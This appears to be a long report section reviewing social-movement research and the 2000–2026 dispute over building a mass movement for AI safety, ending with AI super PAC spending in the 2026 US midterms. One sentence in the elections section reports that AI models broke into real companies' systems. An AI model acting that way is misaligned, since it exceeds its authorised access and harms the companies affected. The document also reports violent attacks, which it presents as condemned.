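Gamson measured whether a group's opponents accepted it and whether the people it represented won new advantages during the campaign or soon after. Groups usually achieved both or neither. Fuller (2005), in *What Works?*, puts the success rate at 49 per cent, counting groups that achieved most or all of the advantages they sought. With only 53 groups, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

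| | Won new advantages | Won none |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accepted the group | 20 | 5 |
| Opponents did not accept it | 6 | 22 |

*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reports that the successful groups tended to be bureaucratic, centralised and free of factional splits. Groups did better if they had a single demand rather than several, and if they rewarded members separately for taking part, which is the remedy Olson proposed for free riding. Disruptive tactics, including violence, were associated with success, while groups that suffered violence did worse. Only one of the 16 groups that wanted to replace or destroy their opponents won new advantages, compared with 25 of the other 37.

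The finding about organisation is a reason to start early, because rules, a staff and a settled leadership take time to build. But Gamson's tables can't show whether organisation came before success or after it. A group may split because it has failed, as the Technocrats did after Howard Scott's disastrous speech, and one that is succeeding may raise the money for a head office.

Some outcomes are also hard to classify. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* gives the example of the Townsend Movement, which campaigned from 1934 for a pension of $200 a month for Americans aged 60 or over, funded by a sales tax. The movement failed by its own standard because Congress never adopted the plan, but it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, and old people gained a great deal.

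### Goldstone's reanalysis

Gamson printed his data in the book, and in 1980 Jack Goldstone used them to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In his article "The Weakness of Organization", he argued that a group's success depended on large national crises and that its organisation and tactics had no effect.

Goldstone and other critics also objected to Gamson's method of comparing groups on one characteristic at a time, which they thought too crude to separate one cause from another. For example, suppose 20 groups want modest reforms and 20 want to overthrow their opponents, and that 80 per cent of the reformers succeed but only 20 per cent of the revolutionaries, whether or not they are centralised. If 15 of the reforming groups and five of the revolutionary ones are centralised, then 13 of the 20 centralised groups will succeed, against seven of the other 20, even though centralisation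 made no difference.

Goldstone also looked at when groups won. He used a stochastic model, in which groups have a certain chance of success in each period. If the chance is 5 per cent a year, about 60 per cent of groups will still be waiting after ten years. If good organisation doubled the chance, only about 35 per cent of the well-organised groups would still be waiting. Goldstone found that the timing of success was independent of how groups organised and what tactics they used.

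That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the sample is so small. If the 26 groups that won new advantages were evenly divided between well-organised and badly organised ones, the well-organised groups could have been winning at twice the yearly rate of the others without the difference reaching the usual standard of statistical significance.

Gamson defended his conclusions in the same journal. Giugni describes the exchange as mostly about methods. Goldstone objected, among other things, to how Gamson had measured success and how many unions he had sampled. Gamson later wrote that the dispute had also revealed different approaches to sociological theory and practice. He included the reanalyses in his second edition.

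According to *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998), most of the other sociologists who reanalysed Gamson's data supported him at least in part. *The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley 1979) considered many characteristics together and found that the most important was not trying to displace opponents, followed by having many allies and avoiding splits. Including violence did little to improve the predictions. In 1992 Frey and colleagues analysed three versions of the data: Gamson's original, one with changes Goldstone had suggested, and one with their own changes. Their results again suggested that displacement and splits mattered.

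The case for unity and limited aims therefore looks fairly strong, and the case for bureaucracy less so. But all these studies use the same 53 groups, so their agreement doesn't show that the findings would hold for other groups.

Gamson and Goldstone may also both be partly right. A war or a depression affects every group in the country, so it can explain why many groups won in the same years, but not why one won and another did not. Gamson himself found that political crises seemed to affect outcomes. If Goldstone is right, early organisers can't succeed sooner by building a better organisation, but they may still gain from already being organised when a crisis comes. Testing that would require comparing groups founded before a crisis with groups founded during it, rather than centralised groups with decentralised ones.

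### Disruption, numbers and radical flanks

Later research suggests that how well disruption works depends heavily on circumstances. Violent strikes were less successful than peaceful ones in Italy between 1878 and 1903, but a study of French strikes found the opposite. Fuller describes research on American organisations of homeless people, which found that disruption worked for groups with allies on the city council, and quieter tactics worked in cities that already had an agency for homelessness. Tactics made no difference for groups with both advantages.

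In the American Sociological Association's *Critical Mass Bulletin* (2024), the sociologist Edwin Amenta looked back on half a century of such work and wrote that the strategies that attract support for a movement often differ from those that bring it political influence, and sometimes damage that influence. A movement can therefore misjudge its prospects if it goes by the size of its membership. The United World Federalists, for example, grew quickly but had no way to bring about a world federation.

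In *What makes a protest movement successful*, Ozden and Glover reviewed the research for Social Change Lab, which studies protest. Among the factors that might help a movement succeed, they found the strongest evidence for large numbers of participants and nonviolent tactics. The evidence was weaker for a diverse membership and a nonviolent radical flank, and there was very little for having committed protesters who turn up regularly. This is discouraging for early movements, which usually have a committed core and few other people. Social Change Lab also surveyed 120 academics in 2023, most of whom considered strategic, nonviolent disruption important to a movement's success. Their opinions presumably rest on much of the same research, so they are not independent evidence.

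Studies of the radical flank effect have reached different answers partly because they measure different things. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg's experiments measured sympathy and found that radical tactics by one group made the moderate group seem less radical, so participants identified with it more. The sociologist Herbert Haines studied donations. He found that those to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), an older civil rights organisation, increased tenfold over several years after more confrontational groups appeared in the early 1960s. White authorities in the Deep South had once considered the NAACP too radical to tolerate, but now it looked moderate. The whole civil rights movement was also gaining attention in those years, which may explain some of the increase.

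Chenoweth and Schock (2017) note that scholars have mostly studied positive radical flank effects in American movements. They compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to remove a government or win independence. Armed groups fighting at the same time did not improve a campaign's chances, and seemed to harm them indirectly by reducing participation. Most technology movements have no armed wing, so the experiments are closer to their situation.

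### How new fields grew

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), a report for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser studied a less public kind of early organising, in which funders and enthusiasts build a new field of research or advocacy. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for conferences, fellowships and professorships, often work.

Bioethics is the case he studies most thoroughly. In the 1960s, new procedures such as heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised moral questions that American doctors mostly neglected. Philosophers and theologians took up these questions, and foundations and other funders gave them perhaps $10 million to $20 million by the end of the 1970s. When government commissions and courts needed experts, they could turn to these bioethicists. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered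 a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 per cent of schools did.

According to a history by Baker that Muehlhauser quotes, European doctors had the same new procedures, but their professional bodies had kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists continued to play a secondary role. This rare comparison of places with the same technology suggests that American bioethicists succeeded largely because doctors had left them room.

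The revival of free-market economics took longer. Twenty-six thinkers met in 1938 to discuss an alternative to both socialism and old-fashioned laissez-faire, and their successors, including Friedman, spent decades developing policies and recruiting academics. Governments adopted their ideas after the economic troubles of the 1970s. Muehlhauser thinks the policies may have succeeded mainly because they benefited large companies and rich people, who paid to promote them. A movement whose ideas would cost such people money can't expect the same help. If he is right, this case is weaker support than it appears for Friedman's claim that the policies adopted in a crisis depend on the ideas already available.

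American conservatives who wanted to change the law began by founding regional law firms that depended on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever government favours suited them. In a 1980 report, Michael Horowitz told conservative donors that most of this work was failing. The donors gradually moved their money to organisations such as the Federalist Society, a network for conservative law students and lawyers, which became very influential. The political scientist Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser follows, found that change came mostly from new organisations, because existing ones adapted late or not at all. A movement that starts early can therefore end up with the wrong organisations, and may have to replace them before it makes progress.

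Muehlhauser also found that supporters of molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, two fields that stayed small, sought popular attention before doing much technical work. Both groups belittled scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. He is very unsure how much this mattered, since the fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

He chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of research on AI risks and partly because useful histories were available. Historians are more likely to write about fields that grew, so his sample probably makes early investment look more reliable than it is. He studied every case quickly except bioethics.

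### Harrison's estimates

Harrison tried to estimate how much protests influenced decisions to hold back a technology. Each estimate is the chance of the outcome with the protests minus the chance without them. For example, if SCoPEx, the Harvard geoengineering experiment, had a 20 per cent chance of being cancelled without protests, an estimate of 50 percentage points would mean that protests raised the chance to 70 per cent.

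| Outcome | Estimated influence of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
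| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Nuclear treaties after Reagan's change of position | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are Harrison's personal judgements, made after only two to five hours of research on each of six case studies, some of which cover several outcomes. He had taken part in AI protests, and says he tried to limit the effect of this on his work. The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because he looked for technologies that people had restrained and protests that might have helped. The list therefore can't show how often protest fails. It omits the campaign against autonomous weapons, for example.

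The estimates are lower for international agreements than for the national decisions that came before them. Harrison gives protest 20 to 40 points for changing Reagan's position but only 5 to 15 for the treaties that followed, and the CFC estimates fall in the same way. This is plausible, since a treaty also needs the agreement of governments that the protesters can't reach.

His cases give mixed support to early organising. The German Greens had opposed nuclear power for about three decades when the Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had recently extended the lives of Germany's reactors, a decision that offered energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit. Facing a threat from the Greens in state elections, Merkel announced a moratorium. A new protest group could not have posed that threat to her party within a few weeks.

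But Harrison's highest estimate concerns Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group launched in July 2018, less than a year before the policy changes he credits it with influencing. The Nevada-Semipalatinsk Movement in Kazakhstan was just as new. It began protesting in 1989 and forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for that year. Both groups drew on concerns that were decades old, so they didn't have to persuade people that the danger existed. A new group protesting against an unfamiliar technology would have to do that first.

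### A technology without precedent

The studies agree that internal conflict is associated with failure, that allies help, and that movements depend on events they don't control. The studies are much less useful for estimating the chances of a movement about an unprecedented technology, because the estimate depends on which earlier cases count as similar.

Harrison wrote partly in answer to *The Coming Wave* (2023), in which the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman argued that societies have never managed to hold back a general-purpose technology for long. The Ottoman Empire, for example, resisted the printing press only until 1727. Harrison objected that individual inventors developed electricity and the telephone, whereas a few very large companies are developing AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. He therefore compared AI with nuclear power, nuclear weapons and GM crops, which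 governments have sometimes restrained. Restraining AI looks almost hopeless if it belongs with Suleyman's cases and only difficult if it belongs with Harrison's, and more research on either set wouldn't show which one it belongs with.

Gamson's results are also hard to apply. Groups that tried to displace their opponents nearly always failed in his sample, and a movement that wants to ban a company's main product is in effect trying to do that. Yet the Anti-Saloon League set out to destroy the entire alcohol trade and succeeded for almost 14 years.

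Goldstone's model assumes that a group that misses one opportunity can wait for another. American groups between 1800 and 1945 often could, because wars and depressions recurred and left Congress, the courts and most employers in place. A technology that quickly changed who held economic or military power might offer only one opportunity, and the people who could grant a movement's demands beforehand might not be able to afterwards.

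## The dispute over a mass movement for AI safety, 2000 to 2026

Many people who worry about advanced AI think they will get only one chance to control it, yet for about two decades hardly any of them tried to organise the public. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It first tried to build a superhuman AI, but soon turned to studying how to make one safe. Others who were worried took research posts, joined AI companies or advised officials.

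Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes two reasons for this. A few well-connected experts seemed more useful than a large group of people who would never draft policy, and publicity might start a race to build the systems that safety advocates feared. The worry about publicity had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

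The quiet approach got results once governments became interested. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's executive order of October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024. But President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and by November the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its Act.

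By then the public was talking about AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of experts in signing a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No laboratory paused, but volunteers could now talk to strangers about the danger without explaining what AI was. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI that spring.

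### The groups and their size

| Group | Main demand | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | An international treaty pausing advanced general-purpose AI | Legal protests, local chapters, emails to politicians |
| Stop AI | A permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence | Civil disobedience at AI companies |
| ControlAI | A ban on developing superintelligence | Briefing legislators, online campaigns |
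| Encode | Laws on particular harms, and safety rules for the largest developers | Youth lobbying, sponsoring bills |
| Humans in Control | An international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control | Training volunteers, especially in early presidential primary states |
| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI in Britain | Marches, university campaigns |
| Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development | Walkouts with other organisations |

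PauseAI comes closest to a conventional membership movement. By its own figures, it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, had groups in more than 15 countries by mid-2026 and received about 200 applications a month from volunteers. Its French chapter, the first to support itself, had a little over 100 paying members. The L-5 Society's budget for 1984 alone was roughly a million dollars in today's money. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.)

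PauseAI's documented results are mostly meetings and signatures. In 2025 its British chapter got 60 politicians to sign an open letter criticising Google DeepMind. In February 2026 it held a conference at the European Parliament, attended by eight MEPs. PauseAI says the event led Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, to suggest limits on developing AI beyond certain capabilities.

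The movement's protests have grown from a very low base. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, by PauseAI's count. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at a second London march, on 21 November, at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports hundreds. Crowds elsewhere are often tiny. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at a September rally held by another group, Stop the AI Race, outside a technology conference. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, once said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting."

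Stop AI's members broke with this law-abiding approach in 2024 and blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, which led to arrests and a trial. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, according to Fortune (2026). This made headlines but did not change what OpenAI was building.

ControlAI and Encode work mainly on legislators. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* compares the extinction risk to nuclear war and asks readers to support a ban. By December 2025 the group had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, though Britain still has no such law. Encode has had more success. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, while she was at school, to fight a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic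 risk scores, and voters rejected the measure. Encode later co-sponsored SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

The newer groups have a wider set of complaints. Pull The Plug says in its *About Us* that it is not against AI but objects to a few American companies deciding how everyone will use it. The group joined the climate group Extinction Rebellion for a march of hundreds of people through London on 5 December 2026. The American group Irreplaceable held a national walkout on 20 October, and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered it from outside OpenAI's headquarters.

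Outsiders have checked few of these groups' claims. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) collects many of these claims, but the groups wrote most of the summaries themselves and nobody verified them. Gates considers grassroots work perhaps the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency and potential. This opinion is informed but not neutral, because Gates founded Humans in Control.

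### What a movement could add

PauseAI mainly argues that experts can persuade a politician without giving her any reason to act. Its organisers report that Saskia Bricmont, a Green member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at the Brussels conference but asked for more public support. A legislator in her position would have to fight an industry that her own government wants to attract, and few voters would thank her for it. Even badly argued letters from constituents could change that, because she would be looking at how many she received.

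Supporters of a mass movement often cite SB 1047, a California bill from 2024. Its drafters tried to make it moderate. It covered only very large or expensive models, and required safety plans, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Supporters conclude that moderation gained the experts nothing, so they needed power. But Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill, a year later, when there was still no mass movement. Experts can evidently win some rules on their own, though they have not won one that most of the industry is determined to stop.

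In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but do not yet consider the issue extremely important. He argues that only a broad movement can show politicians how ordinary people feel, because there are far too few experts to do it.

The second argument is that a movement takes time to build. PauseAI took three years to grow from an online chat server into a federation with paid staff, and some of its local groups collapsed when one or two volunteers moved away or got busy. Its leaders reason, much as Kingdon would, that the capacity to use a policy window has to exist before the window opens. But in mid-2026 they warned that their money would run out in October, and that merely surviving would cost $300,000 a year. Although PauseAI still marched in November, an organisation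 that is always a few months from closing may not last until the event it is preparing for.

In March 2025, some advocates also argued that the 2028 US presidential election should not be the first real test of political support for AI safety. They said a movement has to learn who its supporters are, which messages persuade them and how opponents will attack. It can't learn this by theorising, so it should make its mistakes in a smaller contest. The 2026 midterm elections, in which AI super PACs spent $72.3 million, gave campaigners some practice.

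Humans in Control is organising for 2028 on this basis. It wants AI to matter in the presidential primaries, when candidates are still forming their positions, so that the winner will act early in 2029. The plan is sensible if the important decisions are still open then. Gates, who handed over the leadership in August, now thinks that the chance to slow AI down will probably be short and that money would be useful within weeks.

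### Leicht on demands and results

The policy writer Anton Leicht makes the fullest case against a mass movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025. He agrees that safety advocates have won little lately, but thinks such a movement would leave them worse off.

His first objection is that useful demands go out of date faster than a movement can change them. Suppose campaigners had recruited thousands of people in 2023 to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, or strict rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Laboratories have long since passed both thresholds. Developers now also improve models by using more computing power when the models answer, which a limit on training does not cover. A small group of experts can drop an old proposal in an afternoon, but members who joined a movement because of that proposal may see the change as a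 betrayal.

The groups have responded by asking for outcomes instead of numerical thresholds. PauseAI's demand names no threshold, and its leaders say they would support a better measure if one appeared. Firebell, a membership group proposed by Grace (2026) in *Memo*, would go further and ask members to endorse only a statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency. The Anti-Saloon League is an encouraging precedent because its members trusted its staff to choose each new demand, and they stayed as it moved from local bans to a constitutional amendment.

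Leicht anticipates this reply and argues that the vaguer the demand, the easier it is for politicians to satisfy the public with a law that does nothing about the worst risks. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, worries much less about imperfect rules. She thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little, and that a badly designed rule will usually just slow development, which she would welcome.

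Grace's answer works for clumsy rules that slow AI development, but not for rules that hide it. Leicht gives the example of a company that stops releasing its most advanced models and uses them only internally. Campaigners might celebrate while the company went on building more dangerous systems, with fewer outsiders able to examine them. A movement with a simple demand may not be able to tell the two kinds of rule apart.

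He also points out that AI safety campaigners have no count that would show the risk of extinction falling. Road-safety campaigners could count deaths, so they could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and show each time that they were still pursuing the same goal. The test-ban campaigners measured strontium-90 in children's teeth, but that was a harm already under way.

Members of a movement could see whether they had won a pause, their main demand. Wiblin notes that building superintelligence takes tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, made in a handful of factories and housed in enormous buildings at known locations. Members would have much more trouble judging the partial measures that any movement is likely to win first, which are the ones Leicht has in mind.

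### Jobs, data centres and extinction

Leicht expects people with larger grievances to take over the movement. Complicated arguments about losing control of AI have never drawn large street protests, so organisers will have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies in general. Those people will bring demands that are easier to explain and to win. In a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll, cited by Transformer, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

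The coalitions of 2026 give his argument some support. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, among them National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch. Most existed for other purposes. Opposition to data centres was also growing without help from AI safety groups. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* cites a report that found a "sharp escalation" in local activism in the second quarter of 2025. Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), a guide to American AI politics, treats "AI safety" and "AI populists" as separate factions, which suggests the populists have not yet absorbed the safety faction.

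Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever constituencies organise will shape the result. If safety advocates stay away, he argued, the other grievances will remain but extinction will not be among them. He also traces all the complaints to one problem, that a few investors and executives answer to nobody. PauseAI offers a little evidence for this. It reports that people who came to its February march because of AI's present harms ended up supporting a pause after an assembly at the end of it. But this is PauseAI's own account, and those people had just spent an afternoon with the group.

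PauseAI has also tried to prevent capture through its rules. Chapters must adopt its charter, and the central organisation can revoke their right to use the name. This should stop a chapter from using the name to campaign for something else, but it can't stop members from leaving for a bigger cause, as Bellamy's Nationalists left for the Populists. A safety movement could easily end as the Nationalists did, with its allies' demands met and its own forgotten. For example, governments might limit data centres but make no rule about superintelligence.

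Polarisation is a related danger. Many of Irreplaceable's partners are on the American left. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US said to avoid the climate movement's fate "at all costs", because a cause tied to one party loses the other's support.

### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz promoted a version in the Senate that tied the ban to federal money. State attorneys general and governors from both parties objected, as did child-safety groups, musicians and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

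Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, accepted a compromise that would have limited the ban to five years and exempted laws protecting children and artists. She withdrew her support a day later, after critics said the exemptions were too weak, and proposed removing the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Both sides cite this vote as evidence. People who want a movement see it as proof that public anger can defeat a rich industry. Leicht thinks it shows that the anger already existed, and that it worked because senators believed it was genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year building groups on the populist right, he argues, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the telephone calls by tracing them back to those donors. He thinks the campaign against the moratorium avoided this only because PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically"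 beside Bannon's.

Some of Leicht's opponents answer that votes count regardless of who inspired them. Leicht replies that politicians are not trying to win the 5,000 people in an anti-AI group, but treat them as a sample of a much larger public, and learn little from a sample that somebody has paid to assemble. This is a good argument about how officials interpret protest, but it overstates the effect of sponsorship, which matters less when a group can show that it moves votes. The Anti-Saloon League took Rockefeller's money and still frightened legislators, because they could see the candidates it had defeated.

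The vote is also weaker evidence than its margin suggests, because the ban had already lost its chance of passing and even Cruz voted to remove it. The contest was effectively decided the day before, when Blackburn changed her mind. The governors, attorneys general and broadcaster with a loyal audience who opposed the ban all had organisations behind them, though none had built them for AI safety. They were also blocking a proposal, which Michaud found easier than winning one. Even so, they succeeded only partly, because in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

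Donations from AI company employees will probably make the charge of sponsorship harder to rebut. In a later essay, *The Flood*, Anton Leicht expects many of these employees to become very rich when their employers go public, and some to spend the money on politics. Humans in Control accepts donations from such employees, but not from founders or top executives. A critic could still describe this as one part of the AI industry paying for a campaign against the rest.

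### The lockdown and the attack on Altman's home

Leicht's last objection is that the public and politicians will judge careful experts by the movement's worst moments. He accepts research showing that radicals can help moderates, but only where people can tell the two apart. He doubts that people would do so in AI safety, because its groups share donors and a name that few outsiders understand.

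On 21 November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a reported threat to its employees. Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* reports that Stop AI then distanced itself from Sam Kirchner, one of its founders, saying he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's funds. Kirchner had announced that morning that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

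On the morning of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, and reportedly found a document listing the names and home addresses of AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment." Within two days police arrested two other people over shots fired at the house, with no reported connection to Moreno-Gama.

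Techdirt used the Kirchner case to argue that talk of AI doom turns abstract fears into threats against real people. Similar language had already led the Center for AI Safety to part with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, in 2025, about two weeks after hiring him. He had once said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories, a remark he said he regretted.

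Transformer drew the opposite lesson, that experts had raised the alarm without building anything for frightened people to join. It noted that decades of warnings about climate change had led to few attacks on oil executives, and suggested that political organising gives angry people a safer outlet. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because few climate campaigners have told their followers that a handful of named people might kill everyone within a few years, and that belief makes violence easier to justify.

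Neither case settles whether organising helps. Kirchner had founded a group committed to non-violence, but having that outlet did not restrain him. Moreno-Gama's connection to PauseAI seems to have been slight. A group can expel a member, but it can hardly vet everyone who types on a public server, and its name will appear in the news either way. As Leicht had expected, PauseAI and Stop AI faced questions, reported in Fortune, over an attack that neither had supported.

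The damage he predicted is harder to find. Six months after the attack, nurses, students and consumer groups endorsed the Freeze AI walkout, and PauseAI's November march in London was probably its largest. Some social media comments even approved of the attack, which alarmed people in AI safety, though such comments are a poor guide to public opinion. None of this shows what happened in private meetings with officials, the audience Leicht worried about most. If officials stopped returning experts' calls, there would be no public record of it.

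### Narrow groups instead

Leicht would rather have many organisations that each speak for a particular constituency, such as workers, artists or parents. His model is Encode, a youth group that supported laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Such a group has a definite membership and a demand that does not change with each new AI model. Because it already has its own grievance, larger ones are less likely to displace it. If the group embarrasses itself, few people will blame AI safety researchers.

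The moratorium fight shows both the strength of this design and its weakness. Child-safety groups and musicians helped to defeat the ban, and Blackburn had good reason to listen to musicians, who matter a great deal in Nashville. But the compromise she briefly accepted was aimed at these same groups. Stronger exemptions could have satisfied them while the states still lost their power to regulate the most dangerous systems. Some group therefore has to care about regulating those systems for its own sake. Encode does, as its support for SB 1047 and SB 53 shows, so it is a broader organisation than Leicht's description implies.

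*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is an attempt to combine the two approaches. Its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, alongside ControlAI and PauseAI. Each keeps its own members and reasons for signing, and a scandal at one need not discredit the others. The declaration also has support from both left and right, as did the opposition to the moratorium. But signing required little of these groups, as was true of the 1949 resolutions for world federation. The teachers and actors have not yet had to choose between a rule that protects their jobs and one that limits superintelligence.

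## AI in the 2026 US elections

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first large electoral test of organising around AI. Several groups took part, including Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that campaigned against candidates the AI industry supported. Its funders included the American Federation of Teachers, which had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Some of the groups were founded well before developers disclosed, between July and September, that their AI models had broken into real companies' systems, so the elections also offer a rough test of whether starting early helped.

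### The four networks

| Network | Launch | Main backers | Demands | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | August 2025 | Technology investors, OpenAI's president | Light regulation under one federal law that overrides state laws | Rewards allies and punishes opponents in both parties |
| Public First | A few months later | Anthropic and its staff | Binding safety rules for the most advanced AI | Supports allies in both parties |
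| Guardrails Alliance | By mid-July 2026 | AI workers, teachers' and professors' unions | Safety rules, workers' rights, less AI money in politics | Opposes candidates with industry support |
| Tomorrow Together | By October 2026 | Probably Democratic donors | Regulation of AI and data centres | Opposes Republicans in close races |

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want unwelcome regulation, and spending on friendly ones in either party. The Anti-Saloon League used a similar method, but relied on church votes rather than advertising. Leading the Future and Fairshake also share a strategist, according to Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending.

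The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to the political network Leading the Future, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Its Democratic arm is Think Big and its Republican arm is American Mission.

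Public First began as a response to Leading the Future. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, each lead one of its two arms. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit, Public First Action. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave its money on the condition that the non-profit not spend it on elections. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that the non-profit had passed nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single quarter. That money may have come from other donors, or the condition may not have covered every gift. Outsiders can't check, because the non-profit doesn't have to name its donors. Critics suspect that the rules Anthropic favours would help its business.

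Guardrails Alliance was much smaller, with less than $400,000 in the bank in mid-July. In October it announced $1.2 million of advertising against candidates Leading the Future had supported (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Guardrails Action, apparently a sister organisation, warned candidates to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of spending the same month. One of its leaders, Rob Flaherty, had worked on Kamala Harris's presidential campaign.

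### Where the money went

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that went towards supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety and was seeking the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th congressional district. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him. He came second to Micah Lasher, whom Leicht describes as the presumptive nominee from the start. Leading the Future could claim to have defeated Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

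The super PACs were then much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had also favoured likely winners earlier in the year. According to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*, American Mission spent $747,550 on one Texas Republican and $511,025 on another. Both won their primaries outright, and neither race was ever close. Supporting likely winners may earn goodwill, but it can't show whether AI money changes votes.

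Many of the AI super PACs' advertisements were not about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big advertisement for a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another promoting a Texas Republican, whom American Mission had supported, as a "MAGA warrior".

By 6 November the AI super PACs had spent $72.3 million, according to Gage, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from the safety side. The industry figure is almost certainly too low. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million three weeks earlier. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses federal filings up to 11 November, gives $36.0 million: $27.9 million for candidates and $8.2 million against Bores. Gage's figure therefore seems to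 omit the spending against Bores. Including it brings the total to about $80 million, close to the $79 million across 68 seats reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

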